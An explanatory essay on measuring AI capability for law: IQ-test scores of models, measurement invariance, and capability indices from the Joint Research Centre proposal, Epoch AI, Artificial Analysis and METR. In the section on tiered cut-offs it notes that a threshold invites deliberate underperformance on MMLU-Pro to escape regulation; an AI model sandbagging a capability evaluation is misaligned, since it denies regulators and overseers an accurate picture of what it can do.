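The best-known IQ scores for AI models come from TrackingAI, a site run by the American journalist Maxim Lott. It uses Mensa Norway's online test, which has 35 puzzles similar to Raven's matrices and a 25-minute time limit.

Early in 2024, Lott described the puzzles to models in words. GPT-4 averaged 13 correct answers, for an IQ of 85, according to Best of AI's *AIs ranked by IQ; AI passes 100 IQ for first time* (2024). The weakest models got six right, about what guessing would give, and the best, Claude 3, scored just above the human average. That September, The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reported that OpenAI's o1 answered 25 correctly.

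Lott now tests more than 30 models every week, some on written descriptions and others on images, and publishes the average of each model's last seven attempts. 网易's *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026) reported that by late September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (working from images) had answered all 35 questions correctly in seven consecutive attempts. Lott's site converts a perfect score to an IQ of 151.

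The puzzles have been online for years and may be in the models' training data, so Lott wrote a second set and kept it off the internet. The table combines the reports above with scores from CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* and from ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026).

| Model | Public Mensa Norway test | Lott's unpublished test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2024) | 85 | – |
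| o1 (September 2024) | 121 | – |
| o3 (April 2025) | 136 | 116 |
| Claude 5 Fable (July 2026) | – | 130 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 145 | 136 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 151 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, from images (September 2026) | 151 | – |

The gap between the two tests was 20 points for o3 and 9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. One set of puzzles may be harder than the other, so these gaps are not an exact measure of the effect of having seen the answers. Scores on the unpublished set rose from 116 to 136 in about fifteen months, which is better evidence that models have improved at this kind of puzzle.

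The human norms cannot support a score of 151. The reported conversions (85 for 13 correct answers, 148 for 34 and 151 for 35) exactly fit the mean of 18 and standard deviation of 5 in the earlier example, so each puzzle adds three points throughout the scale. On a bell curve, only about one person in 3,000 reaches 151. A norm sample of 2,000 people would be expected to contain fewer than one such person, which is too few to check whether the last puzzles should each add three points. Mensa Norway reports no human result above 145. Lott's scale continues for two more puzzles, to 151, and cannot distinguish between models that answer every puzzle correctly.

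Other conversions give different scores. VentureBeat reported that the site AI IQ put Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at about 131, and that TrackingAI had scored it at 141. By September, TrackingAI's score for the model was 145. If a statute set its threshold at an IQ of 140 without naming the test, companies would be unsure whether it covered this model.

### Uneven results on different questions

Those scores all come from puzzles about shapes, whereas a full IQ test also covers words and numbers. 网易 (NetEase) reports that in March 2023 a Finnish psychologist gave ChatGPT the verbal parts of a Wechsler test and calculated a verbal IQ of 155. Yet ChatGPT couldn't answer when asked for the first name of the father of Sebastian's children. The psychologist couldn't give it the visual parts of the test because it had no way to see them.

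In *Evaluating the Intelligence of large language models* (2025), Abdelkarim, Lu and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, on 14 sections of verbal, numerical and visual questions. GPT-4 answered 79% of the verbal questions and 53% of the numerical ones correctly. The estimated IQ was about 125 on text and 103 on images. No model scored above 20% on missing-number puzzles. Mean IQ rose with model size, from 89 for the smallest models to 131 for the large ones, but the gains were uneven across the sections.

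These models are now several generations old. GPT-6 Astra's perfect result from images suggests that the visual gap is now much narrower, at least on matrix puzzles. But GPT-5 did poorly on the image puzzles that Haznitrama and colleagues used, so the size of the gap may also depend on which pictures the tester chooses. A reader can't tell from a high total score whether such gaps remain.

Scores also depended on how the models were set up. *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Bing Chat reached an IQ of up to 132 in its "creative" mode and scored lower in its other two modes, although all three used the same underlying model with different hidden instructions. In another part of the study, a model revised its answers after other models criticised them. Criticism from a large model improved a small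 model's answers, but criticism from a small model led a large model to abandon some correct ones. A person's IQ score also varies with sleep and nerves, but examiners have a standard procedure for testing people, and a legal test would need one for models.

### Measurement invariance

Measurement invariance is the condition that allows a comparison between two groups. It requires test-takers of equal ability to have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use a definition by the psychometrician William Meredith:

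F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y), for every score, every ability level y and every group g

X is the scores on the test's questions, ξ (xi) is the hidden ability, and F is the probability of getting a given score or lower. The equation means that once we know a test-taker's ability, also knowing their group should not change our prediction of the scores.

Researchers usually test a simpler, linear version:

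score on question i = αᵢ + λᵢ × ξ + εᵢ

This is Spearman's equation with one addition, αᵢ, the score we expect from someone whose ability is 0. As before, λᵢ is the loading, and εᵢ is the part of the score that ability doesn't explain. Researchers estimate α and λ separately in each group and check whether the values match across groups.

Suppose a test has 20 word questions and 20 figure questions. Ability is 0 for the average adult and rises by 1 for each standard deviation. A model has read so much text that it knows most of the words whatever its ability, so its expected scores follow a different formula on that part. Leaving luck aside:

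| | Word questions | Figure questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 + 3ξ | 10 + 3ξ | 20 + 6ξ |
| Models | 16 + ξ | 10 + 3ξ | 26 + 4ξ |
| A person with ξ = 1 | 13 | 13 | 26 |
| A model with ξ = 0 | 16 | 10 | 26 |

The person and the model both total 26, which the human norms convert to an IQ of 115. That is right for the person, but the model's ability is only that of an average adult, so its IQ should be 100. Subtracting 15 points from every model's IQ wouldn't fix the scale, because the error shrinks as ability rises. At ξ = 3, both formulas give a total of 38.

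A weaker condition, metric invariance, requires only equal loadings. If the model's word score were 16 + 3ξ, the model would always score six points higher than a person of the same ability, so we still couldn't compare its level with a person's. But three extra points would mean one more unit of ability for either of them, so we could use the test to measure how much a model had improved.

The condition can also fail between two models. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so law counts almost six times as much in a simple average. Training a model on legal texts will raise its overall score, but it would be odd to say the model had become more intelligent in general.

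### Fifty runs of Claude 3 Opus

In *Nonhuman Intelligence*, the blogger Cremieux tried to test invariance directly, using 26 matrix puzzles from a study of people. Cremieux typed out the puzzles in words, as Lott had done, and gave them to Claude 3 Opus fifty times. A single factor fitted the human data very well, with loadings between 0.77 and 0.90 on groups of three or four puzzles.

The same analysis was impossible for Claude, because it gave almost the same answers every time, which left too little variation to analyze. The experiment therefore neither confirmed nor refuted invariance.

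Even if the answers had varied, fifty runs of one model would have been the wrong sample. With the usual assumption that ability and luck are unrelated, the linear equation gives:

variance of score i = λᵢ² × variance of ξ + variance of εᵢ

All fifty runs come from the same model, which we can treat as having one level of ability. The variance of ξ is then 0, so the first term disappears whatever the loading λᵢ is, and λᵢ can't be estimated. A higher randomness setting would make the answers differ more, but it would add only to the last term. Fifty runs are like fifty sittings by one person who forgets each sitting before the next. They can show how repeatable a score is, which makes Lott's seven-attempt average useful, but they can't show how ability varies across a population.

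Some researchers create a varied sample by telling a model to play different characters. This is unconvincing for an ability test, because a model that gets puzzles wrong while playing a weak student is following instructions. A sample of many different models comes closer to a population. Sühr and colleagues counted about 4,500 models on one public leaderboard, but many derive from a few parent models, a problem that also affects studies of the general factor.

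Cremieux also found that groups of people with different amounts of training in the puzzle rules tended to find the same puzzles difficult, but Claude's successes were almost unrelated to theirs. This difference doesn't seem to be due to Claude reading the puzzles in words instead of seeing pictures. When 36 people recruited on the chat platform Discord took the written version, their results matched those of the other people and had a correlation of −0.08 with Claude's.

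This is weak evidence that Claude 3 Opus was solving the puzzles differently from people. With only 26 puzzles, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.45 to 0.32. Cremieux wrote the post under a self-imposed one-hour limit and relied on someone else's word that these were the study's questions. The model is also from 2024, and newer results look more human. On Lott's site, nearly every model solves the first ten Mensa puzzles, while only five solve the last and two solve number 33. The puzzles get harder for people in roughly the same order, but that doesn't show that the loadings match.

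### The argument against human tests

Sühr and colleagues make the most complete case for giving up human tests. The ICML machine-learning conference listed a version in 2026 as *Position*. They compare an IQ test for a model to a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm, which may display a number although the robot has no pulse. Their argument has five premises:

1. A psychological test is calibrated to a particular population, whose responses determine which questions it includes and how to interpret the scores.
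2. Language models don't belong to that population, so nobody can assume that their answers depend on the hidden trait in the same way.
3. Without measurement invariance, equal scores need not mean equal amounts of the trait.
4. A human-like score is weak evidence that a model has the trait, because simpler causes can produce the same score.
5. Correlations with other AI benchmarks don't settle the matter, because those benchmarks may measure something else, such as pre-training compute.

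They conclude that treating such scores as strong evidence of human-like traits is an "ontological error", and that researchers should develop tests for AI instead.

Few psychologists would dispute that tests are calibrated to populations, and comparing groups requires invariance, meaning that the test measures the same trait in the same way in each group. But these premises show only that a machine IQ lacks support. Calling it a category error would require showing that models lack the trait or have a different one. Sühr and colleagues concede that nobody can prove a model lacks personality, and that researchers can test only whether the human theory explains a model's answers as well as it explains people's.

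The argument about simpler causes is strongest for personality tests, its main example. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, people average between 2.89 and 3.66 on the five main traits. A model that gives the same answer to every question scores 3, because half the questions are worded the opposite way and scored in reverse. Its scores therefore look like an ordinary person's, even though it hasn't responded to the content. Ability tests, by contrast, have right answers, and the chance of guessing all 35 Mensa puzzles correctly is less than one in 10²⁷, so luck is not a plausible explanation for a perfect score. Heavy practice on similar puzzles could explain it, but then it would be unclear how well the model would do on other tasks.

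The premise about compute is harder to assess. Model size, one part of training compute, accounted for only some of the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's data.

Sühr and colleagues also worry that giving language models human tests encourages misplaced trust in them. They point to models' results on the bar exam and to three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had invented. The connection is plausible, but they offer no evidence that the lawyers relied on an exam score.

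### What defenders of the scores can say

A score can be useful without measuring the same thing in machines as in people. An insurer can use a driver's age to predict accidents without knowing why age matters, and a regulator could likewise use puzzle scores if they predicted what models can do. Sühr and colleagues partly agree, citing studies in which researchers rebuilt the test sets for image-recognition programs and found that accuracy changed but the programs' ranking stayed much the same. They add that rankings are reliable only among models trained on the same data, which excludes most comparisons between companies and every comparison with people.

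So far, the direct evidence that models' IQ scores predict their performance on other tasks is poor. Lott's scores jumped when reasoning models arrived, as did results on many other benchmarks. But among the ten models that Haznitrama and colleagues tested, scores on matrix puzzles had almost no correlation with standard benchmarks. Cremieux cites a study of people that shows how prediction can fail even when the questions stay the same. Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad gave students a medical admissions exam twice. Scores from the first attempt were related to intelligence and predicted grades over three years, while scores from the second were related much more to memory and did not predict grades. A model's score may also fail to predict performance if it comes mainly from practice on similar puzzles.

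Another defence is that shared questions allow a limited comparison. If a model and a person take the same 35 puzzles, we can say which of them solved more without a theory of intelligence. An employer may need only that comparison if the test covers a task the model will actually perform. But jobs rarely involve solving matrix puzzles, so the usefulness of the results depends on what they imply about other tasks.

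People and models can sometimes be compared using only the questions that work the same way for both. In the invented test, the figure questions follow the same formula for both groups. On those alone, the person would get 13 right and the model 10, and we would correctly infer abilities of 1 and 0. Psychometricians call such questions anchor items and use them to link the scales of different groups. Anchor items are hard to identify because the scores alone don't show whether models are unusually good at words or unusually bad at figures for their ability. Choosing them takes some outside evidence about which questions work alike for both groups.

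### Evidence that would make a machine IQ meaningful

A useful study would use new, unpublished puzzles, including some hard enough to separate the best models. Researchers would give them to several hundred people and to as many separately trained models as they could find, with the same wording or images and a fixed allowance for reasoning. They could then check whether puzzles that are hard for people are also hard for models, and whether α and λ match. The main limit might be the number of separately trained models, since a few dozen is a small sample for this kind of analysis.

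Norms based on models alone would avoid the comparison with people, but they would soon go out of date. Suppose a reference group of models averages 18 correct answers with a standard deviation of 5. A model with 25 correct gets an "IQ" of 121. If the next year's group averages 30 with a standard deviation of 4, the same model's score falls to 81, although the model hasn't changed. A law would have to freeze the reference group or accept a threshold that shifts as new models change the average and spread.

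A training experiment like the one that could separate Epoch AI's deep and contingent worlds would help here too. If training a copy of a model further on matrix puzzles alone raised its IQ score by 20 points and improved nothing else, the gain would clearly not be in general ability. Sühr and colleagues see being able to intervene in this way as one of the field's advantages over psychology. They also suggest fine-tuning models on a task before testing them, so that all of them have had similar preparation.

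The last requirement is that the scores predict performance on other work. Researchers would record the scores first, then measure the same models on unrelated tasks, such as finding software flaws or planning an experiment. The scores would need to improve on forecasts that use only training compute, release date and ordinary benchmarks. If they did, a regulator could act on them even if invariance between people and models failed, but should report them as puzzle scores. Calling the score an IQ and saying that a model is cleverer than 99.97% of people would still require evidence of invariance.

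## Capability indices and where a legal line would fall

A capability index combines a model's results on several benchmarks into one number. Unlike an IQ score, which compares a model with people, it compares the model only with other models. That is enough for the EU's AI Act, which defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models but doesn't say how to score them. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) sets out a scoring method. It is an outside study written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and does not represent the Commission's position. The paper describes its worked example as a proof of concept with many known failures and says a real version would have to be much more rigorous.

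### Choosing the tests

The proposal suggests six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro is a broad exam with ten possible answers to each question, and HumanEval consists of short programming problems. GPQA Diamond covers science, and MATH Level 5 covers competition mathematics. SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench test models as agents that repair real software and build machine-learning systems, respectively. Both are expensive to run, so a developer would use a subset of the tasks, such as 50 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, though the worked example leaves both benchmarks out.

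Hobbhahn and colleagues want benchmarks that the field accepts, measure general abilities and cost little. As a rough guide, a test should cost no more than $1,000 and take no more than three days of a skilled person's time. It should also not be saturated, which they define as the three best models scoring within one percentage point of the ceiling. The regulator could lower the ceiling if some answers in the key are wrong. The questions should be public if developers are to test their own models, but public questions can end up in training data, so the proposal also allows the regulator to keep a hidden set.

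The instructions for running the tests are fairly specific. On the four question-and-answer benchmarks, the model reasons in writing without seeing worked examples, and the tester averages three runs, except on MMLU-Pro, which is run once. For the agent tests, the model gets a command line, Python and a file editor. Hobbhahn and colleagues don't ask for the best possible set-up because they need only the differences between models, but those differences can also depend on the set-up, as they did on ARC-AGI-3.

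### From four results to one number

The regulator keeps a table of many models' scores on every benchmark in the set. It standardises each benchmark's scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, then runs a principal component analysis. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret the first component as general capability. Among their 33 models, it explained 69% of the variance, and the next two components explained 18% and 6%.

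Once the means, standard deviations and component weights are fixed, the developer only has to multiply each result by that benchmark's multiplier, add the four products and subtract 5.25.

| Benchmark | Weight after standardisation | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 26.4% | 2.60 |
| GPQA Diamond | 25.1% | 3.27 |
| MATH Level 5 | 25.1% | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | 23.3% | 1.98 |

Each result is entered as a fraction, so 73.5% becomes 0.735. Subtracting 5.25 gives the average model in the table a score of 0. A model that answered everything correctly would score 4.90.

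GPQA Diamond has the largest multiplier because the 33 models' results were less spread out on it than on the other benchmarks, not because anyone decided that science matters most. Each multiplier is a component weight divided by a standard deviation, and the four benchmarks have nearly equal weights after standardisation. The standard deviations, worked back from the multipliers, are about 15 percentage points for GPQA Diamond and 20 to 24 for the others. One extra point on GPQA Diamond therefore raises the score as much as 1.65 extra points on HumanEval. A different set of models would give different multipliers.

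As a simpler alternative, the proposal would let the regulator take a plain average or set the weights itself. Hobbhahn and colleagues think this would lose little accuracy, and a company could check the result with a calculator.

### GPT-4o and Mistral Large

The legal threshold is the score of a reference model that the regulator considers just capable enough to regulate. The worked example uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Hobbhahn and colleagues call an arbitrary choice. The model with the next lower score is Mistral Large.

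| | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | MATH Level 5 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% |

Putting these results into the formula gives:

GPT-4o: 1.911 + 1.436 + 1.095 + 1.786 − 5.25 = 0.98

Mistral Large: 1.812 + 1.370 + 1.279 + 1.715 − 5.25 = 0.93

With unrounded multipliers, the scores are 0.993 and 0.942. The gap is about 0.051 with or without rounding, and dividing it by 3.27 gives 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points on GPQA Diamond. That benchmark has 198 questions, so Mistral Large would reach the threshold with just over three more correct answers, which means four in a single run. The heavier legal duties would then apply to it as well, although its ability would hardly have changed. On the plain average, the models are even closer, at 63.80% and 63.45%.

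Any sharp threshold, including one based on training compute, will have some models just below it. But a developer can plan its compute in advance, while it may not be able to predict whether its model will answer four questions on a science test correctly.

The choice of reference model matters far more than the choice of weights. With GPT-4o as the reference, nine of the 33 models are covered, including Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Google sold as a fast and cheap alternative to its larger model. Hobbhahn and colleagues say that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic references. Neither is in their table, but o1-preview is, and with it as the reference only two models are covered.

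### Cut-offs that end testing early

To spare weaker developers the full set of tests, the proposal puts them in order of cost:

1. The developer runs MMLU-Pro. If the model scores below 65%, testing stops, and the regulator does not assume that it has high-impact capabilities.
2. The developer runs GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, with cut-offs of 40% and 45%.
3. If the model gets through, the developer runs the remaining benchmarks and calculates the overall score.

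Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the percentages as illustrative. GPT-4o and Mistral Large reach the last step, while GPT-4o mini stops at the first with 63.2%. In the sample, the cut-offs never exempt a model that the full formula would have covered.

A law would need to word the second step more precisely, because the proposal doesn't make clear whether falling below one cut-off is enough to end the testing. Claude 3 Opus, for example, scored 44.4% on GPQA Diamond but 37.7% on MATH Level 5. The cut-offs could also contradict the formula. A model with 64% on MMLU-Pro and full marks on the other three tests would have an overall score of 3.96, higher than any model in the table, yet its testing would end at the first step. Such uneven results are unlikely from an honest test, but the first cut-off makes MMLU-Pro the obvious test for a developer to underperform on deliberately.

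### Robustness tests and the DeepSeek-R1 result

Hobbhahn and colleagues checked how much the ranking changed when they altered the data. They measured the change with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of models at a time:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Tau ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed rankings. The 33 models form 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.91 means that about 23 pairs are in opposite order in the two rankings.

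| Change to the data | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random noise, standard deviation 2.5 percentage points | 0.97 |
| Random noise, 5 points | 0.91 |
| Random noise, 10 points | 0.82 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 20 of the 33 models removed | 0.98 |
| 30 of the 33 models removed | 0.81 |

For the 10-point noise, the study prints 0.72 next to 0.82, but without ties only 0.82 corresponds to a whole number of swapped pairs.

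Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes. That is fair for the ranking as a whole, because most of the 528 pairs are models so far apart that moderate noise would rarely reorder them. But the law depends on the few models near the threshold. Noise of 2.5 points on each benchmark, the mildest they tried, shifts a model's overall score by about 0.13. That is more than twice the gap between GPT-4o and Mistral Large, which would change places in roughly 39% of trials.

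At least one result in the table is plainly wrong. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest reasoning models of early 2025, ranked 31st of 33, while DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on, ranked fifth. R1 kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer, so it scored 7% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among the four options would get about 25%. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out this failure and warn that there may be others. Another may be Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, which is listed as scoring 73.3% on MATH Level 5, slightly above o1-preview, but 8.3% on MMLU-Pro. The researchers filled in a few missing results statistically, which may explain the discrepancy.

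A mistake like the one with R1 would barely lower Kendall's tau. If R1 deserved fifth place, dropping it to 31st would reverse the order of 26 pairs, and tau would still be 0.90. Under the tiered procedure, R1's 49.9% on MMLU-Pro would also have ended the testing before anyone saw the absurd science result. The proposal lets the regulator substitute its own result if it gets a substantially better one with the same method. That would help only if the regulator had some reason to rerun the test and gave the model more tokens.

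### Benchmarks that wear out

All four benchmarks in the formula are no longer useful for telling the best models apart. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its index in September 2026 because the benchmark was saturated. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists GPQA Diamond as a legacy test, along with MMLU-Pro and MATH-500, a sample of problems from the same collection as MATH Level 5. In the 2025 study, OpenAI's o3-mini had already scored 95% on MATH Level 5 and 97% on HumanEval, and Hobbhahn and colleagues considered HumanEval plausibly saturated at the time.

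This is a normal lifespan, since Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Under the proposal, the regulator would therefore revise the benchmarks, threshold and testing instructions every six months. The threshold should fall between the weakest model that counts as one of the most advanced and the strongest that doesn't. Someone has to decide which models count as most advanced before setting the threshold, so the formula mainly extends that decision to models released later.

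New benchmarks also require new multipliers and a new zero point, so a score of 0.99 on the old formula has no equivalent on the new one. The regulator could run the old reference model on the new tests if the model's developer still makes it available. Otherwise, the regulator needs a way to put results from different tests on one scale.

### Item response theory

Exam boards have the same problem when this year's students and last year's sit different papers. Item response theory (IRT) solves it by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. In the version that Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, each test is a whole benchmark:

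expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly the expected score rises as C passes D. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model with a capability of 150 should therefore score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. Scores rise from 20% to 80% over about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. A steeper benchmark separates models of similar ability better, but it saturates sooner and so is useful over a shorter range.

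An invented example shows how the linking works. Suppose an old test has a difficulty of 120, and both it and a newer test have a slope of 0.1. Model A took only the old test and scored 50%, so its capability is 120. Model B scored 88% on the old test, so its capability is 20 points above that test's difficulty, or 140. B also scored 27% on the new test, so that test's difficulty is 10 points above B's capability, or 150. Model C took only the new test and scored 73%, so its capability is 10 points above that test's difficulty, or 160. We can therefore estimate that C is 40 points ahead of A, even though they have no test in common.

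The estimate relies entirely on B. If B's training data had included some of the old questions and B had scored 95% on that test, its capability would be estimated at 149. The new test's estimated difficulty and Model C's estimated capability would rise by the same nine points, even though C's own results hadn't changed. Using more models that have taken both tests makes the estimate more reliable, as long as they don't all share the same flaw.

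### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) developed this approach to compare models across many years, and the Epoch Capabilities Index applies it to data that Epoch AI keeps updating. The calculation estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together, using only benchmark results and no assumptions about a model's compute or release date. A model qualifies if at least four of its results fall between 10% and 90%, because results near either end of the scale are weak evidence of how capable it is.

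The raw scale has no natural units, so Epoch AI sets it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It publishes a 90% interval for every model except those two, which have none because their scores define the scale. The numbers resemble IQs but are not based on a human average.

A 10-point gain on the index multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor wherever the model starts, about 2.2 for WeirdML and 8.2 for ARC-AGI. A threshold for the rate of progress needs this property. However, it holds only within the statistical model, and Epoch AI cautions that other things people care about may not rise in step with the index.

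Many models now come with several effort settings, but the index uses one score per model. According to Aigazine, a news site, Epoch AI takes a model's strongest result across all settings. This suits a regulator who wants to know what a model can do at its best. But if the best setting differs from test to test, the combined score may be higher than any single setting would achieve.

The top score keeps rising. Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 161 in June 2026, two points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months and eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

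Several features of the index would cause trouble in a statute. A model's score can shift when other models' results are added, because all the scores are calculated together, and Epoch AI says it may revisit the anchors. A law could handle this by freezing a version of the data and naming a reference model, such as GPT-5, instead of a number. Developers supply some of the results and can choose which to publish, though Epoch AI adds its own tests and independent leaderboards to limit the bias. Specialised models may also score low despite being very capable in their field.

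Companies can also build private versions. A reference page titled *Epoch AI* describes one used internally at Anthropic, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. Its scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's because too few results connect the internal and public data. If a law referred to "the index" without specifying whose, a company could truthfully report a number that outsiders couldn't interpret.

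### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis combines benchmarks more simply, with a weighted average. Version 5 of its Intelligence Index, launched on October 27 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), gives office work, coding, science and general knowledge a quarter of the weight each. One of the nine tests in these categories, FrontierCode, checks whether the person in charge of a software project would accept a model's changes. It has a weight of 15%, so a 20-point gain on that test alone raises the index by three points.

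Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50, and the best open-weight entry, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46.

These scores are lower than those of some older models on older versions of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a score of 60 in April, but by June, after a revision, the same model at the same effort setting scored 55. Claude Opus 5 led with 63 in August, after Artificial Analysis had upgraded the AI models that grade answers and updated one test. Those changes slightly raised the scores of unchanged models.

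A law that set its threshold at 60 without naming a version of the index would have covered GPT-5.5 in April but not in June. It would have covered Claude Opus 5 in August but not its successor, Opus 5.5, in October. Artificial Analysis replaces tests to keep the index useful to people choosing a model today, and a frozen version would soon stop serving that purpose. For comparisons over time, it launched a separate Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as an IRT estimate of general capability.

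Version 5 improves on the Joint Research Centre example in one respect, because 60% of the index now comes from tests with private questions or answers. This makes it harder to train on the answers, but a company could no longer check its own score without the tester's help. A regulator would also have to accept grading by models made by the companies the law would regulate. Panels of Claude, GPT and Gemini models judge the work in AA-Briefcase, a simulated office project that counts for 15% of the index.

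### METR's time horizon

METR expresses capability in hours of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model is expected to complete half the time. METR pays professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

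chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 0.7, a model with an 8-hour horizon should complete about 80% of 2-hour tasks. The equation has the same form as Epoch AI's, but difficulty comes from human working time instead of other models' results. Adding new models therefore can't change an old model's horizon, though changing the human times can.

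A time horizon in hours is easier to understand than an index score, but it is also easier to misread. An 8-hour horizon does not mean a model can work alone for eight hours or replace an employee for a day. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic marking. The people who set the times were new to each task, so an employee who knew the project would often be faster. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all kinds of valuable work.

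The horizon also reflects only average success on tasks of a given length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The estimated doubling time was about 3.6 months, which would multiply horizons tenfold in a year. METR needed the new tasks because only 31 of the 228 tasks in its earlier set, introduced in January (METR, 2026), took people eight hours or more. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

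Near the top of that earlier set, the results became sensitive to the statistics. When METR corrected a modelling mistake in March, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the human times, which METR treats as exact. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

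In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions whether equal multiples of time mean equal progress. Fithian refitted the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks, using the data to estimate how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for a model. Difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rises steadily after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A regulator who treated each doubling as the same amount of progress would have overestimated the early gains.

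### Fixed and moving lines

A line fixed at one level of ability covers more models every year as more developers reach that level. A moving line, like the one Brundage and colleagues proposed for audits, rises as the most capable models improve. The table gives one example of each on the four scales.

| Scale | Fixed line | Moving line |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Research Centre formula | GPT-4o's score, 0.99 | the score of a reference model chosen every six months |
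| Epoch Capabilities Index | GPT-5's score, 150 | 8 points below the best (153 in June 2026) |
| Artificial Analysis, version 5 | 50 | 5 points below the best (53 in October 2026) |
| METR time horizon | 24 hours | half the best horizon (13.5 hours in November 2026) |

The AI Act's definition calls for a moving line, because the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced" models keep rising. A line fixed at GPT-4o's score covered nine of 33 models in early 2025. Now that the best models are close to full marks on all four benchmarks, the same line would cover many that are far from the frontier.

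A legal line at 150 on the Epoch index would cover models at least as capable as GPT-5. By June 2026 the best open-weight models had probably crossed it, if they were the usual eight points behind the leader. If the line instead moved to stay eight points below the leader, those models would score almost exactly at the line. Small errors in the index would determine whether the law applied to models that anyone can download.

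How often a moving line changes depends on competition among the top models. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led its index for about a year and that no model since has led for much more than three months. If a regulator updates the line every six months, the leader may change more than once between updates. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the line would fall seven points behind before each update, nearly the whole gap between open and closed models.

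The distance from the leader also determines which companies a law covers. On the October scores from Artificial Analysis, a line five points below the top score would cover only Anthropic and OpenAI. A line eight points below would add Google, and one twelve points below would add Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi. The index provides no basis for choosing among these distances, and each company would have an interest in which one is chosen.

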